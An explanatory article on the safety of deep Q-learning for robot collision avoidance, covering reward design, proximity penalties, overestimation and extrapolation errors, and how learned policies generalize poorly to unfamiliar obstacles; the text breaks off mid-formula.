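# Safety of deep Q-learning for collision avoidance: why learned navigation policies fail on unfamiliar obstacles

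## How a deep Q-network learns to avoid obstacles

Collision avoidance is the part of robot navigation that keeps a robot from hitting walls, furniture, people and other vehicles. Engineers long wrote the rules for it by hand. In the widely used dynamic window approach, a program lists the combinations of speed and turning rate that the robot can reach in the next moment, scores each one for progress and distance from obstacles, and carries out the best. Reinforcement learning replaces the handwritten score with trial and error. A robot, usually a simulated one, tries actions, a program grades each outcome with a number called the reward, and training favours the actions that lead to more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action.

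A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes in the robot's sensor readings and outputs a number, called a Q-value, for each available action. The Q-value is the predicted sum of future rewards if the robot takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The robot's policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method for video games, and within a few years robotics groups were using it to steer robots. Robots trained this way often do well among the obstacles they trained on but collide with obstacles that are larger, faster or differently shaped.

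### The task

The TurtleBot 3 is a wheeled research robot that measures less than 20 centimetres in every direction. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained it to cross an unfamiliar arena without a map. At each step the policy receives nine numbers. Seven are distances from a lidar, a sensor that measures range with laser beams. The beams are 30° apart, cover the half-circle in front of the robot and reach one metre. The other two are the direction of the goal and the distance to it. The policy's network is small, with two hidden layers of 16 units each and three outputs, one per action: move forward 5 centimetres, turn left 30° on the spot, or turn right 30° on the spot.

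On an ordinary step, the robot's reward is three times the number of metres it has moved closer to the goal, minus 0.001 for the time spent. A forward step straight at the goal gives a reward of 0.149, and a turn on the spot gives -0.001. Reaching the goal adds 1, and hitting something subtracts 1.

This arrangement is close to standard and has hardly changed. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same components: lidar distances, the goal's relative position, and rewards for success, collision and progress. It adds only the robot's speed and turning rate to the input. In both cases the policy acts only on local readings, which do not contain everything needed to predict what happens next (partial observability).

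One run, called an episode, ends when the robot reaches the goal, collides or runs out of time. Researchers usually summarise many episodes by the success rate, the share that reach the goal, and the collision rate, the share that end in a collision. The two rates can add up to less than 100% because some episodes time out. Amir and colleagues trained policies with double DQN (a variant of DQN explained below) and with two algorithms that learn a policy directly, Reinforce and proximal policy optimization (PPO). They kept 780 policies, each with a success rate of at least 96% in training. Yet in some situations, some of these policies alternated endlessly between turning right and turning left. Each turn restored the readings that had triggered the previous one, and the policy always chooses the same action for the same readings. A robot in that loop neither reaches the goal nor collides.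 A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence of good navigation without the success rate, since a robot that never moves forward doesn't hit walls either.

### The learning rule

At the start of training the Q-values are arbitrary. Each step of experience then supplies four things: the situation s, the action a, the reward r, and the situation s′ that followed. Q-learning, an algorithm that predates deep networks by decades, combines them into a target for the Q-value of the action just taken:

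target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor, 0.99 for the TurtleBot. If the episode ended at s′ there is no future to add, and the target is just r. The old estimate then moves part of the way toward the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [target − Q(s, a)]

where α, the step size, sets how far. With a small table of situations that would be the whole algorithm. A neural network has no table cell to overwrite, so, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, write out the rule, training shifts the network's weights in the direction that brings Q(s, a) closer to the target, in proportion to the gap. Those same weights produce the Q-values of every other situation. An experience in one corridor therefore changes the robot's behaviour in corridors it has never entered, for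 better or worse.

Learning this way from one step after another works poorly because consecutive steps are almost alike. DQN instead stores its experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, which breaks up the correlations. Amir and colleagues kept the latest 5,000 steps and drew 128 at a time. The original algorithm samples uniformly, so a collision is no more likely to be drawn than a step across open floor, and newer steps eventually replace it in the memory.

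Because the target depends on the network being trained, every update would also change the target for the next one. To limit this problem, DQN computes targets with a second copy of the network, called the target network, which changes more slowly. Blum, Crowley and Lykotrafitis (2022), in *Vision-based Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, updated their target network only at the end of each episode. Amir and colleagues moved theirs 0.5% of the way toward the main network at every step.

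Finally, the robot has to try actions that it does not yet rate highly. With probability ε it ignores the Q-values and acts at random, and ε shrinks as training goes on. Blum and colleagues start ε at 1. It comes close to its floor of 0.1 about halfway through the 1,000 training episodes and stays there. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026) uses DQN as a comparison method on an obstacle-avoidance task, and its DQN training curves include actions taken at random. The curves can therefore lie below what the same network achieves when it always takes its top-rated action.

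Two refinements have become common. Double DQN (DDQN) addresses the maximum in the target, which tends to pick out whichever estimate happens to be too high. The main network chooses the best next action, and the target network supplies that action's value:

target = r + γ · Q_target(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′) in the main network

An action that one network overrates by chance then inflates the target only if the other network overrates it too. The dueling network changes the architecture instead. One branch estimates how good the situation is regardless of what the robot does, another estimates how much better or worse each action is, and the network combines the two into Q-values. In a wide empty room, where nearly any action will do, the network mostly needs to learn the first estimate. A DQN with both refinements is called D3QN, for dueling double DQN.

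### One update by hand

Suppose the TurtleBot stands right in front of a wall, the network gives "forward" a Q-value of 0.2, and the robot drives forward and hits the wall. The episode is over, so the target is −1 (ignoring the sliver of progress on the last step). With a step size of 0.1 the new Q-value is

0.2 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.2) = 0.08

After one update on the crash, the network still predicts a small positive return for the action that caused it. A second update on the same experience lowers that action's Q-value to about −0.03, and after ten updates it is about −0.58. Whether the robot repeats the mistake in the meantime depends on the Q-values of the other two actions. One update is enough to change its choice if turning left has a Q-value of 0.1, but two are not enough if that value is −0.05.

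The previous step brought the robot up to the wall without a collision. The target for that step is its own small reward plus 0.99 times the value of the best action at the wall. Suppose the network has by now learned that going forward there is worth −1, turning left 0.3 and turning right 0.1. The highest value is 0.3, so the target is 0.297 plus the small reward. The −1 doesn't lower the value of driving up to the wall, because the robot can still turn away from there.

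In a situation with no good way out, by contrast, the three action values might be −1, −0.9 and −0.95. The best is −0.9, so the target one step earlier is −0.891, and the low value has carried back by a step. Discounting barely weakens it, so a crash that no action can prevent still counts for about −0.90 ten steps before it happens. But because the target uses the maximum, a low value carries back only if every next action is bad. That never happens to this robot beside a standing wall, because it turns on the spot and only the forward action can cause a collision.

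Q-learning calculates the value of driving up to a wall by assuming that the robot's next decision will be the right one. The calculation is correct if the robot turns away at the last moment, because the robot then loses no reward by approaching the wall. But if the network misjudges the wall when the robot gets there, no earlier Q-value will have steered the robot onto a wider path.

### From a simulator to a real robot

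Thousands of crashes are acceptable only in simulation, so the method was useful in practice only if a policy learned there also worked on a real robot. *Towards Monocular Vision based Obstacle Avoidance through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) was an early and much-cited sign that it could. Xie, Wang and colleagues trained a D3QN entirely in simulation and ran it on a Turtlebot whose only sensor for avoiding obstacles was a single ordinary camera.

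A single camera image contains no direct measurement of distance, and simulated images differ from real ones in lighting and texture. To address both problems, the system uses one network to estimate a depth image, which gives a distance for every pixel, from the camera image. The D3QN then chooses actions from the depth image. The simulator provides exact depth, but the real robot would have only rough estimates, so Xie and colleagues added random noise and blur to the simulated depth images. They describe this step as critical to the transfer from simulation to the real robot.

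The robot chose between two forward speeds, 0.2 and 0.4 metres per second, and among five turning rates, which makes ten combinations. It could not choose to stop, and it had no goal to reach. The reward for each 0.2-second step was the forward speed times the cosine of the turning rate times the length of the step, so it favoured driving fast and straight. A collision carried a penalty of 10. A full-speed step straight ahead earns at most 0.08, so one crash cancels out the reward from at least 125 steps, or 25 seconds of driving.

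In the simulator, D3QN learned about twice as fast as plain DQN. DQN's average reward levelled off near 10, while both double-network versions climbed higher. Xie and colleagues also tested a real robot in places that had not been part of the training. They ran 20-second trials through a doorway, along a corridor with an obstacle in the middle, and in an office, and longer trials in a room cluttered with boxes, chairs, a bin and a suitcase. The robot got through, with some unsteady steering as it approached a printer in the doorway test.

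That was a striking result for 2017, and it explains much of the enthusiasm that followed. But the task had no goal, and so no success rate, and the paper gives no collision rate for the real-world runs. It is therefore good evidence that transfer is possible but weak evidence of how often it fails. Five years later, Blum and colleagues addressed two of its gaps. They combined a DQN with a learned model of the environment (an approach called deep Dyna-Q) and trained a simulated robot to find the exit of a room using 20-by-7-pixel camera images, in some versions with up to three moving cylinders in the way.

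### Where DQN stands in 2026

Newer algorithms have replaced DQN for steering directly from sensor readings. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tabulates representative policies that map sensor readings to actions. None of the five trained by reinforcement learning uses DQN; four use PPO and one uses DDPG, an algorithm that outputs a continuous command, such as an exact speed. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier survey by some of the same researchers that covers 138 works, also describes PPO and DDPG in this role.

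One reason is that DQN needs a finite list of actions, which becomes long when the choice of speed and steering is fine-grained. Amir and colleagues cite earlier work that weakens this reason, in which controllers with a few discrete actions often beat continuous ones at navigation. Hardware probably matters as much. PPO learns from fresh experience produced by the current policy, and a modern simulator can generate it by running thousands of robots in parallel on one graphics processor. *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* (2026) calls PPO the de facto standard among algorithms that learn this way, because it is stable and scales to such simulators. In *Choosing the Arena*, Haja, Kelmoua and colleagues (2025) reviewed 87 studies and found that PPO dominates in Isaac Sim, a simulator built for this kind of parallel training. DQN and its variants still appear in 7 of the 24 studies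 that the review tabulates, sometimes only for comparison.

In navigation among people, however, value-based methods, the family that includes DQN, are the most popular, according to Kabir and Mysorewala (2025) in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*. Their table of these methods has 25 entries, 19 of them labeled DQN, while the table in which PPO is the most common method has 18 entries. The DQN label is applied loosely, since the survey's text describes at least two of the 19 as learning the value of situations without a separate value for each action. Many of these systems also receive the positions and velocities of nearby people as input, which is far more processed information than seven lidar distances.

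DQN can also assist handwritten planners. In *D3DWA* (2026), a D3QN picks the settings of a dynamic window planner, which then chooses the motion. Other work still uses DQN to control the vehicle directly. *UAV Trajectory Optimization via Improved Noisy Deep Q-Network* (2026) reports a variant that learns faster than plain DQN to fly a drone among obstacles, but it includes no tests on continuous actions.

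Much of the evidence on safety now comes from PPO policies, and it may not all apply to DQN. Both algorithms should share the faults that arise when the sensor readings leave out an obstacle's speed, the training scenes never contain a narrow pole, or the reward does not penalize near misses. Faults that arise in the Q-values themselves can be studied only by testing DQN. The shift to PPO has not solved the general problem. Shen, Gupta and colleagues still list limited generalization and limited safety guarantees as the weaknesses of policies that act directly on observations.

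### What "never seen in training" can mean

Papers on learned navigation often report tests in an "unseen environment", meaning one not used in training. The phrase covers at least three situations, and a policy can do well in one and badly in another.

The mildest form of unfamiliarity is a new layout of familiar obstacles. Blum and colleagues place their cylinders at random at the start of every episode, so practically every layout is new to the robot, but the cylinders and the room stay the same. A good score on new layouts shows that the network has not simply memorised routes, but the test conditions come from the same generator as the training conditions.

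A new shape, size or appearance is a bigger change, as with the chairs and the suitcase in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. How much it matters depends partly on the sensor. A lidar returns only the distance to the nearest surface along each beam, and Amir and colleagues argue that this makes their policies insensitive to the actual shape and size of obstacles and so encourages generalization. The argument holds for colour and texture, but less well for shape, because shape still affects the distance readings. With beams 30° apart, neighbouring beams are about half a metre from each other at a range of one metre, so a chair leg can stand between them and be missed, while a wide box at the same distance is detected by two or more beams.

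Obstacles can also be unfamiliar in how they move. They may move when those in training stood still, or move faster or less predictably. Such an obstacle can look just like one from training, and the seven distances at a given instant can match a training example exactly, but the right action can differ because of where the obstacle will be a second later. Changes of shape and changes of motion are both examples of distribution shift, a difference in kind between training and test conditions, but a new layout from the same generator is not.

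Blum and colleagues call an environment dynamic only if obstacles move during an episode. They note that many papers on vision-based navigation use the word for obstacles that change position between episodes but stand still while the robot drives. By the stricter definition, these obstacles are static. The "dynamic" tests of Xie and colleagues fall somewhere in between, with boxes and other objects that shifted from place to place in a numbered sequence as the robot drove around the room. Avoiding a box that has turned up in a new spot does not show that the robot can judge the path of a person walking toward it.

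## Why a collision penalty alone leaves little safety margin

A small distribution shift, such as an obstacle a centimetre or two wider than those in training, can turn a policy that rarely collides into one that usually does. One cause is the reward. The TurtleBot of Amir and colleagues receives a penalty of 1 for hitting something, and its reward otherwise depends only on progress and time, so it gets the same reward for passing a box at one centimetre as at fifty.

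Such a reward has the same value at every clearance above zero, where clearance is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle surface. Anything that penalizes a later arrival therefore makes the shortest collision-free path the best one. The shortest way around a pillar runs along its surface, so the path with the highest total reward passes as close to the pillar as the robot's movements allow. Discounting has this effect even without a penalty for each step, because with γ = 0.99 an arrival five steps later is worth about 5% less.

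Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen papers on self-driving cars whose safety reward is a penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. They point out that a near miss then scores the same as a safe pass. The problem doesn't show in training, where a robot can skim every obstacle without a collision. But the same robot will hit an obstacle whose surface extends slightly farther than those it trained on.

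### What a detour is worth

Take a reward of +1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step, and ignore discounting. The robot can squeeze past an obstacle or take a completely safe detour that is five steps longer. The detour costs 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. A collision costs 11 in all, the penalty of 10 plus the arrival reward of 1 that the robot no longer gets. If p is the chance of a collision on the shortcut, the shortcut has the higher expected reward whenever

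11 · p < 0.05, which means p < 0.45%

A robot that takes the shortcut and crashes once in 250 passes is therefore following the best policy for this reward.

Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to about 0.05%. But the threshold matters only if the shortcut sometimes ends in a collision during training. If the training obstacles are always the same size and the robot moves precisely, p is zero even at a clearance of one centimetre, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. Sensor errors, wheel slip or drifting obstacles during training make close passes risky, so the best path leaves roughly enough clearance to allow for them.

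A DQN's random exploratory actions don't teach it to keep a wider margin, even though a random move beside a wall can cause a crash, because the Q-learning target doesn't account for later random moves. In a standard teaching example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per move and 100 for falling off, and makes about one move in ten at random. Q-learning learns the route right along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off during training because of its random moves. Sarsa, a related algorithm whose targets use the action the agent actually takes next, learns a longer route farther from the edge.

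Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied a similar calculation to nine published reward functions for driving. They compared a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Under seven of the nine, the crash scored higher than staying parked. They also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher on average than driving. Even under the strictest function, driving still scored higher at 2,000 times the crash rate they estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. By the same test, ignoring step costs, driving scores higher than staying parked under the example reward above as long as fewer than one trip in eleven ends in a crash.

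With a much larger collision penalty, a policy that still drives badly may correctly learn not to move at all, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest starting with a small penalty and increasing it as the driving improves.

### Penalizing closeness

The usual remedy is a proximity term, which lowers the reward when the robot is near an obstacle, before any contact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance of Mobile Robots* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists graded rewards based on a safety radius among the standard parts of a reward, along with terms for arrival and collision. For traffic, Abouelazm and colleagues prefer to base this term on the time left until a collision rather than on distance, since a short gap to another car is not always dangerous.

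In a DQN, a proximity penalty also lowers Q-values that a collision penalty does not change. In the earlier TurtleBot example, the −1 for hitting the wall did not lower the value of driving up to it. A proximity penalty of 0.2 for stopping that close lowers the target for that step by 0.2, whatever the robot does next.

Whether a reward term for obstacle distance adds a safety margin depends on its form. The reward in *D3DWA*, where a D3QN tunes a handwritten planner, subtracts a fixed amount when the robot approaches the nearest obstacle and adds the same amount when it moves away. When the robot drives past a single obstacle, the two roughly cancel whether it passes at one centimetre or at fifty, so the term gives it little reason to keep a wide berth. A classical theorem covers the exact version of this cancellation. If the added reward is the change in some function of the robot's situation,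 with the later value discounted, the best policy stays the same. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) cites the theorem and deliberately uses a term outside its scope, which penalises the robot for being close rather than for getting closer.

The main objection to proximity terms is also that they change the best policy. Knox and colleagues argue that a reward should measure outcomes, such as collisions, and that heuristics such as rewarding distance from other vehicles can backfire. Their rule works well when training reproduces the real risk of a close pass. If the training obstacles never vary in size, however, close passes cause too few collisions in training to reflect that risk, and a proximity term provides a rough estimate of the missing risk.

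### An arm that cannot detect the pillars

Hao tested the argument on a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm must bring its tip within 3 centimetres of a goal, and at least one of two upright pillars always blocks the straight path there. The policy receives the position and velocity of the tip and the position of the goal, but nothing about the pillars. The pillars stand in the same places in every episode, apart from a random drift of up to 15 millimetres, so the policy can learn roughly where they are, but it cannot detect their radius.

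Hao trained policies with PPO at a pillar radius of 30 millimetres and tested them at radii up to 55 millimetres. The reward without a proximity term includes penalties of 0.05 for every step and 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. The proximity term adds a penalty that begins 80 millimetres from a pillar's surface and rises quadratically to 1.5 per step at contact. The full reward also penalizes passing over the pillars, but no policy did this. Each figure below is the average of 30 separately trained policies. Safe success is the share of episodes in which the tip reaches the goal without touching a pillar.

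| Pillar radius | Safe success without proximity term | Safe success with proximity term |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 45 mm | 22.8% | 94.3% |
| 50 mm | 17.2% | 93.5% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

At the training radius the two groups do not differ significantly, so a test at that size does not reveal the risk from larger pillars. Their clearances do differ, as the tip's closest approach to a pillar surface averaged 9.6 millimetres without the term and 47.9 with it. The policy has no information about the pillars, so it sends the tip along the same path whatever their size. Without the term, that path passes 39.6 millimetres from the pillar's centre, so a pillar with a radius of 40 millimetres leaves no clearance. With the term, the distance is 77.9 millimetres, which leaves 22.9 millimetres of clearance at the largest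 radius.

Hao also tried increasing the collision penalty. A penalty 25 times larger left the average clearance at 9.9 millimetres, and one 50 times larger raised it to 17.3. At the largest radius, only one of ten policies with the 25-fold penalty and two of ten with the 50-fold penalty kept a safe success rate of at least 50%, while all 30 policies with the proximity term did. This fits the detour calculation. The pillars' drift makes very close passes risky in training, so a large enough penalty leads the policy to keep some clearance, but only about as much as the drift requires. A still larger penalty might do better, but Hao did not test one.

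The margin lengthened the path by about 19%, from 0.48 to 0.57 metres, and at the training radius the arm failed to reach 5.7% of its goals, though without colliding. These failures were concentrated at the far edge of the goal area, and Hao did not establish why.

Information about an obstacle is of little use to a policy unless the reward also favors staying away from it. To test whether the policies without the proximity term failed only because they could not detect the pillars, Hao trained another set that received each pillar's position and the distance to its surface. At the largest radius, these policies still collided in 83.1% of episodes when trained without the proximity term, compared with at most 1.2% when trained with it.

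The size of these effects is partly due to the set-up, in which the tip can pass through a pillar and continue to the goal for a small penalty of 0.2 per step. Hao chose this because in early runs where a collision ended the episode, policies without the proximity term collided every time, so the comparison would have been between a policy that learned and one that did not. A mobile robot that stops at its first crash has a stronger incentive to avoid contact, but no stronger incentive to keep five centimetres of clearance rather than one.

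### Drones in unfamiliar clutter

*ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) studied a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that steers by a forward-facing depth camera. Its proximity term penalizes speed near obstacles in any direction. The baseline reward already penalized flying toward a nearby surface, so the experiment tests whether an additional penalty before contact helps, not whether a proximity term works better than a collision penalty alone.

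On new scenes resembling those in training, the baseline and a policy with only the proximity term added each succeeded about 99% of the time and collided about 1% of the time. Those scenes came from the first stage of training, in an empty walled arena, so they are weak evidence of how the two policies compare in clutter. The cluttered tests covered 18 scenarios with 5 to 80 obstacles, various shapes and arena sizes, and commanded speeds from 0.5 to 10 metres per second. Over 2,304 flights per policy, the complete ClearNav system succeeded in 97.1% and collided in 2.9%, while the baseline succeeded in 90.3% and collided in 8.2%.

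That comparison does not isolate the effect of the proximity term, because ClearNav also has a reward for looking ahead along the route and a penalty for flying sideways, and it trained on a wider range of speeds. To test the term separately, Azad and colleagues flew the policy with only the proximity term in four of the 18 scenarios, using the same commanded speeds for it and the baseline. Collisions fell from 8.4% to 2.6%. In the original tests, the complete system had cut collisions in the same four scenarios from an average of 9.6% to 3.9%. The term alone produced about as large a reduction as the complete system, although the commanded speeds differed between the two tests. Nobody has tested the term alone in the other 14 scenarios.

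The drone with the proximity term also flew faster on average than the baseline, at 2.73 against 2.04 metres per second, so general caution does not explain the gain. Azad and colleagues report collisions and speed but not clearance, so the drone may have taken wider paths or only slowed down at the right moments. In tests with moving obstacles, the complete system's advantage was not statistically significant. The proximity term depends on the current distance to an obstacle, not on where the obstacle is going.

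### Why the argument applies to DQN

Neither study used DQN. Hao's main results come from PPO, and Azad and colleagues trained their policies with a differentiable simulator, which let them calculate how each change to the network would alter the outcome of a flight. The argument about the reward still applies to DQN, because which path earns the most reward does not depend on the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues judge reward functions separately from learning algorithms for the same reason.

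Hao also repeated the experiment with soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, which are closer to DQN. Both learn Q-values from a replay memory but output continuous movements instead of choosing from a list. Without the proximity term, their clearances were 7.8 and 8.3 millimetres, and their safe success rates at the largest radius were 2.9% and 5.1%. With the term, the success rates were 85.1% and 85.5%, even though two of the 20 policies for each algorithm failed to learn the task.

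The effect should therefore have the same direction in DQN, but the exact figures may differ. A TurtleBot that moves in 5-centimetre steps and 30° turns cannot follow a surface at a distance of one centimetre, and its coarse movements may leave some clearance by accident. Errors in the Q-values can also push the robot closer to an obstacle or farther away. Determining the size of the margin would require an experiment that varies the proximity term in a DQN and measures clearance.

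### A buffer of fixed width

A proximity term does not teach the policy anything about obstacle size. In Hao's experiment, it moved the path outward only during training, so each extra millimetre of obstacle radius then reduced the margin by a millimetre. Collisions reappeared in 0.9% of episodes at a radius of 50 millimetres and reached 5.3% at 55. A conventional planner that received the pillars' positions and radius kept about 49 millimetres of clearance at every size and never collided, though its paths were more than twice as long. A robot with lidar can measure the distance to a larger obstacle's surface, but the distance it keeps still depends on the reward it trained with.

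The designer has to choose the width of the proximity zone in advance. When Hao halved it to 40 millimetres, the clearance shrank to 25 millimetres and collisions at the largest radius rose to 42%. Doubling the weight of the proximity term almost eliminated collisions, but three of ten policies then never learned to reach the goal.

No single safety margin suits every place. Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation*, report that for indoor robots a wide margin causes detours and timeouts, while a narrow one permits risky shortcuts when distance estimates are off. Their system generates 16 candidate paths and ranks them using a learned margin that widens in open areas and shrinks in tight corridors, but never below 10 centimetres. It reached the goal in 78.3% of 300 simulated episodes, compared with 71.0% for a similar planner with fixed constraints.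 The new ranking also scores smoothness and detours, so the adaptive margin may account for only part of the gain. Other approaches vary the obstacle size during training or use a barrier function to enforce a minimum distance at run time.

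## How the network values situations it was not trained on

A proximity penalty affects a robot's behaviour only through the Q-values, and training makes those accurate only for situations like the ones the robot has experienced. The TurtleBot's network outputs three Q-values for any nine input numbers, including combinations that never occurred in training. For those combinations, the Q-values are extrapolated from the training data, but nothing in the output indicates this. A Q-value of 0.35 has the same effect on the robot's choice whether it is based on thousands of similar steps or none.

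A model can fit its training data closely and still give wrong values for situations outside it. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this with polynomials instead of a network. For each of ten actions, they fitted a curve to the exact true values at a set of sampled situations, leaving out two neighbouring ones. A sixth-degree curve was not flexible enough to pass through every sample. A ninth-degree curve passed through all of them but had larger errors where samples were missing.

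### From a wrong value to a collision

Suppose the TurtleBot trained only among walls and wide boxes, and now stands right in front of a thin pole. The middle lidar beam returns a few centimetres and the other six return the full metre. In training, a short reading in the middle always came with short readings beside it. Most of the input now resembles open floor, where driving forward has a high value, so the network might produce these estimates (the numbers are invented):

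| Action | True Q-value | Estimated Q-value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1.00 | 0.35 | +1.35 |
| Turn left | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Turn right | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 |

The robot drives into the pole because the network overestimates the value of one bad action by more than it overestimates the good ones. Turning left is the best action, but forward has the highest estimate, even though the other two estimates are almost exactly right. If all three estimates were 1.35 too high, they would be 0.35, 1.65 and 1.45, and the robot would still turn left. It would also turn left if only the forward estimate were wrong and it were 1.35 too low.

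The network's errors differ between actions because it has more experience with some actions than others. If ten of the 5,000 steps in the TurtleBot's replay memory involve a thin pole, one of them appears, on average, in about every fourth training sample of 128 steps. Each step shows the result of only one action, usually the one that had the highest Q-value at the time. With three actions and a 10% chance of a random move, the robot takes each of the other two on about 3% of steps. The ten steps involving a pole would then include, on average, less than one example of either.

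During training, the robot tries overrated actions, crashes and lowers their values. But as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) points out, training never directly reduces errors on situations and actions outside its data. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so a robot that has hit a pole once will hit it again from the same position.

### Why the maximum favours errors

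Taking the maximum in the target produces overestimates on average, even if the errors average zero. Van Hasselt and colleagues calculated the size of this bias for equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. With m actions, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.5 for the TurtleBot's three actions and about 0.82 for the ten actions of the camera robot that Xie and colleagues built.

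The bias grows with the spread of the errors. *ADDQ* (2025) proves this for a simple problem with random rewards, where the minimum overestimation rises with both the variance of the rewards and the number of actions. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that estimates can vary far more where data is scarce, so overestimation can be worst there.

The formula of van Hasselt and colleagues applies when every action is equally good, as in the middle of an empty room, where a wrong choice does little harm. Beside a familiar wall, the values of driving forward and turning away differ by more than a point, so small errors cannot reverse the choice. An unfamiliar obstacle is dangerous because the error can be larger than the difference between those values.

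### How errors spread during training

Q-learning builds its targets partly from the network's own estimates (called bootstrapping), so a wrong value in one situation becomes part of the target for the situation before it. In the earlier dead end, where the three actions are worth −1, −0.9 and −0.95, the correct target one step earlier is −0.891. If the network has little experience of the second action and gives it a value of 0.2, the target becomes 0.198. Ten steps before the dead end, the value is about 0.18 instead of −0.81, ignoring the small rewards along the way. Because the target uses only the highest estimate, this one error is enough to keep the dead end from lowering the values used in every earlier decision, even if the other two estimates are exactly right.

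Such errors are common in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated its future rewards in all 49 Atari games they tested, though the effect on its play varied. DQN played Pong optimally despite a slight overestimate, while in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores dropped when the overestimates began.

The problem is worst when the memory contains no example. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) studied it in robots that learn from a fixed set of recorded steps and named it extrapolation error. One remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that appear in the data, which eliminates the error in deterministic problems small enough for a table of values. Giving rare examples more weight does not have the same effect because reweighting cannot reconstruct absent steps, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes. A DQN that trains in a simulator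 has an advantage over one with fixed data because it can collect more experience, but only of obstacles that the simulator contains.

### What double DQN changes

Van Hasselt and colleagues raised the median Atari score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human player's (with random play counting as zero) by switching from DQN to double DQN and changing nothing else. They also started games from positions a human expert had reached, to check whether the policies had merely memorised sequences of moves. In those games, the median was 47.5% with DQN and 88.4% with double DQN.

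The main and target networks are not independent, because the target network is copied from the main one. Immediately after each copy, the two are identical and double DQN reverts to ordinary Q-learning. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes the bias as only partly reduced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, notes that some estimation error remains and the result still depends on the quality of the targets.

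Double DQN offers little protection against errors involving the thin pole. Both networks learned from the same replay memory, which contains no poles, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. The second network is also not used after training, so the robot then chooses its actions exactly as it would with plain DQN. Prioritized replay, which draws surprising steps more often, could increase the influence of ten pole examples on training, but it cannot help if the memory contains no poles.

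### DQN in altered Atari games

In the Atari game Freeway, the player moves a chicken across several lanes of traffic. Reaching the other side scores a point, and a collision pushes the chicken back. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used the game's built-in variants, which have different traffic, to test how well DQN generalizes. They trained five networks on the default version for 50 million frames each, then ran each network for 100 episodes on every variant without further training. They repeated this with regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They combined a penalty on large weights with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

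| Freeway variant | Trained on default | Trained on default, with regularization | Trained on the variant | Repeating one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Faster, heavier traffic with buses | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| The same traffic, but a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

DQN scored 31.4 on the default version. Its score fell by half when cars changed speed and almost to zero in faster, heavier traffic, where it did worse than a policy that ignores the traffic and repeats a single action. Scores on the two heavy-traffic variants rose early in training on the default version and then fell as that training continued, a typical sign of overfitting. Some DDQN navigation policies also lose safe behaviour as training continues.

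Regularization helped, but less than one might infer from the table. In heavy traffic, it only raised DQN's score to about what repeating one action achieves, which is weak evidence that the network had learned to avoid cars. The gain with speed-changing cars is stronger evidence, because that score is well above 7.5. A variant of Space Invaders with a wider player's ship and moving shields is closer to the problem of larger obstacles, since a wider ship has less room to dodge. On that variant, DQN scored 140 without regularization and 146 with it, while networks trained on the variant scored 699.

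Further training on the variants had a much larger effect. Farebrother and colleagues trained the regularized networks for another 50 million frames on each variant, after which the networks scored 25.4 in both kinds of heavy traffic. Networks trained there from scratch for 100 million frames scored 7.5 and 2.5.

### A learning rule that encourages memorising

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the weakness to temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning and builds targets from the estimate for the next step. Their analysis splits the error in the values into components, each with a number λ that describes how it changes from one step to the next. For a fixed policy and a table of values, each component shrinks as

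error after time t = initial error × e^(−(1 − γλ)t)

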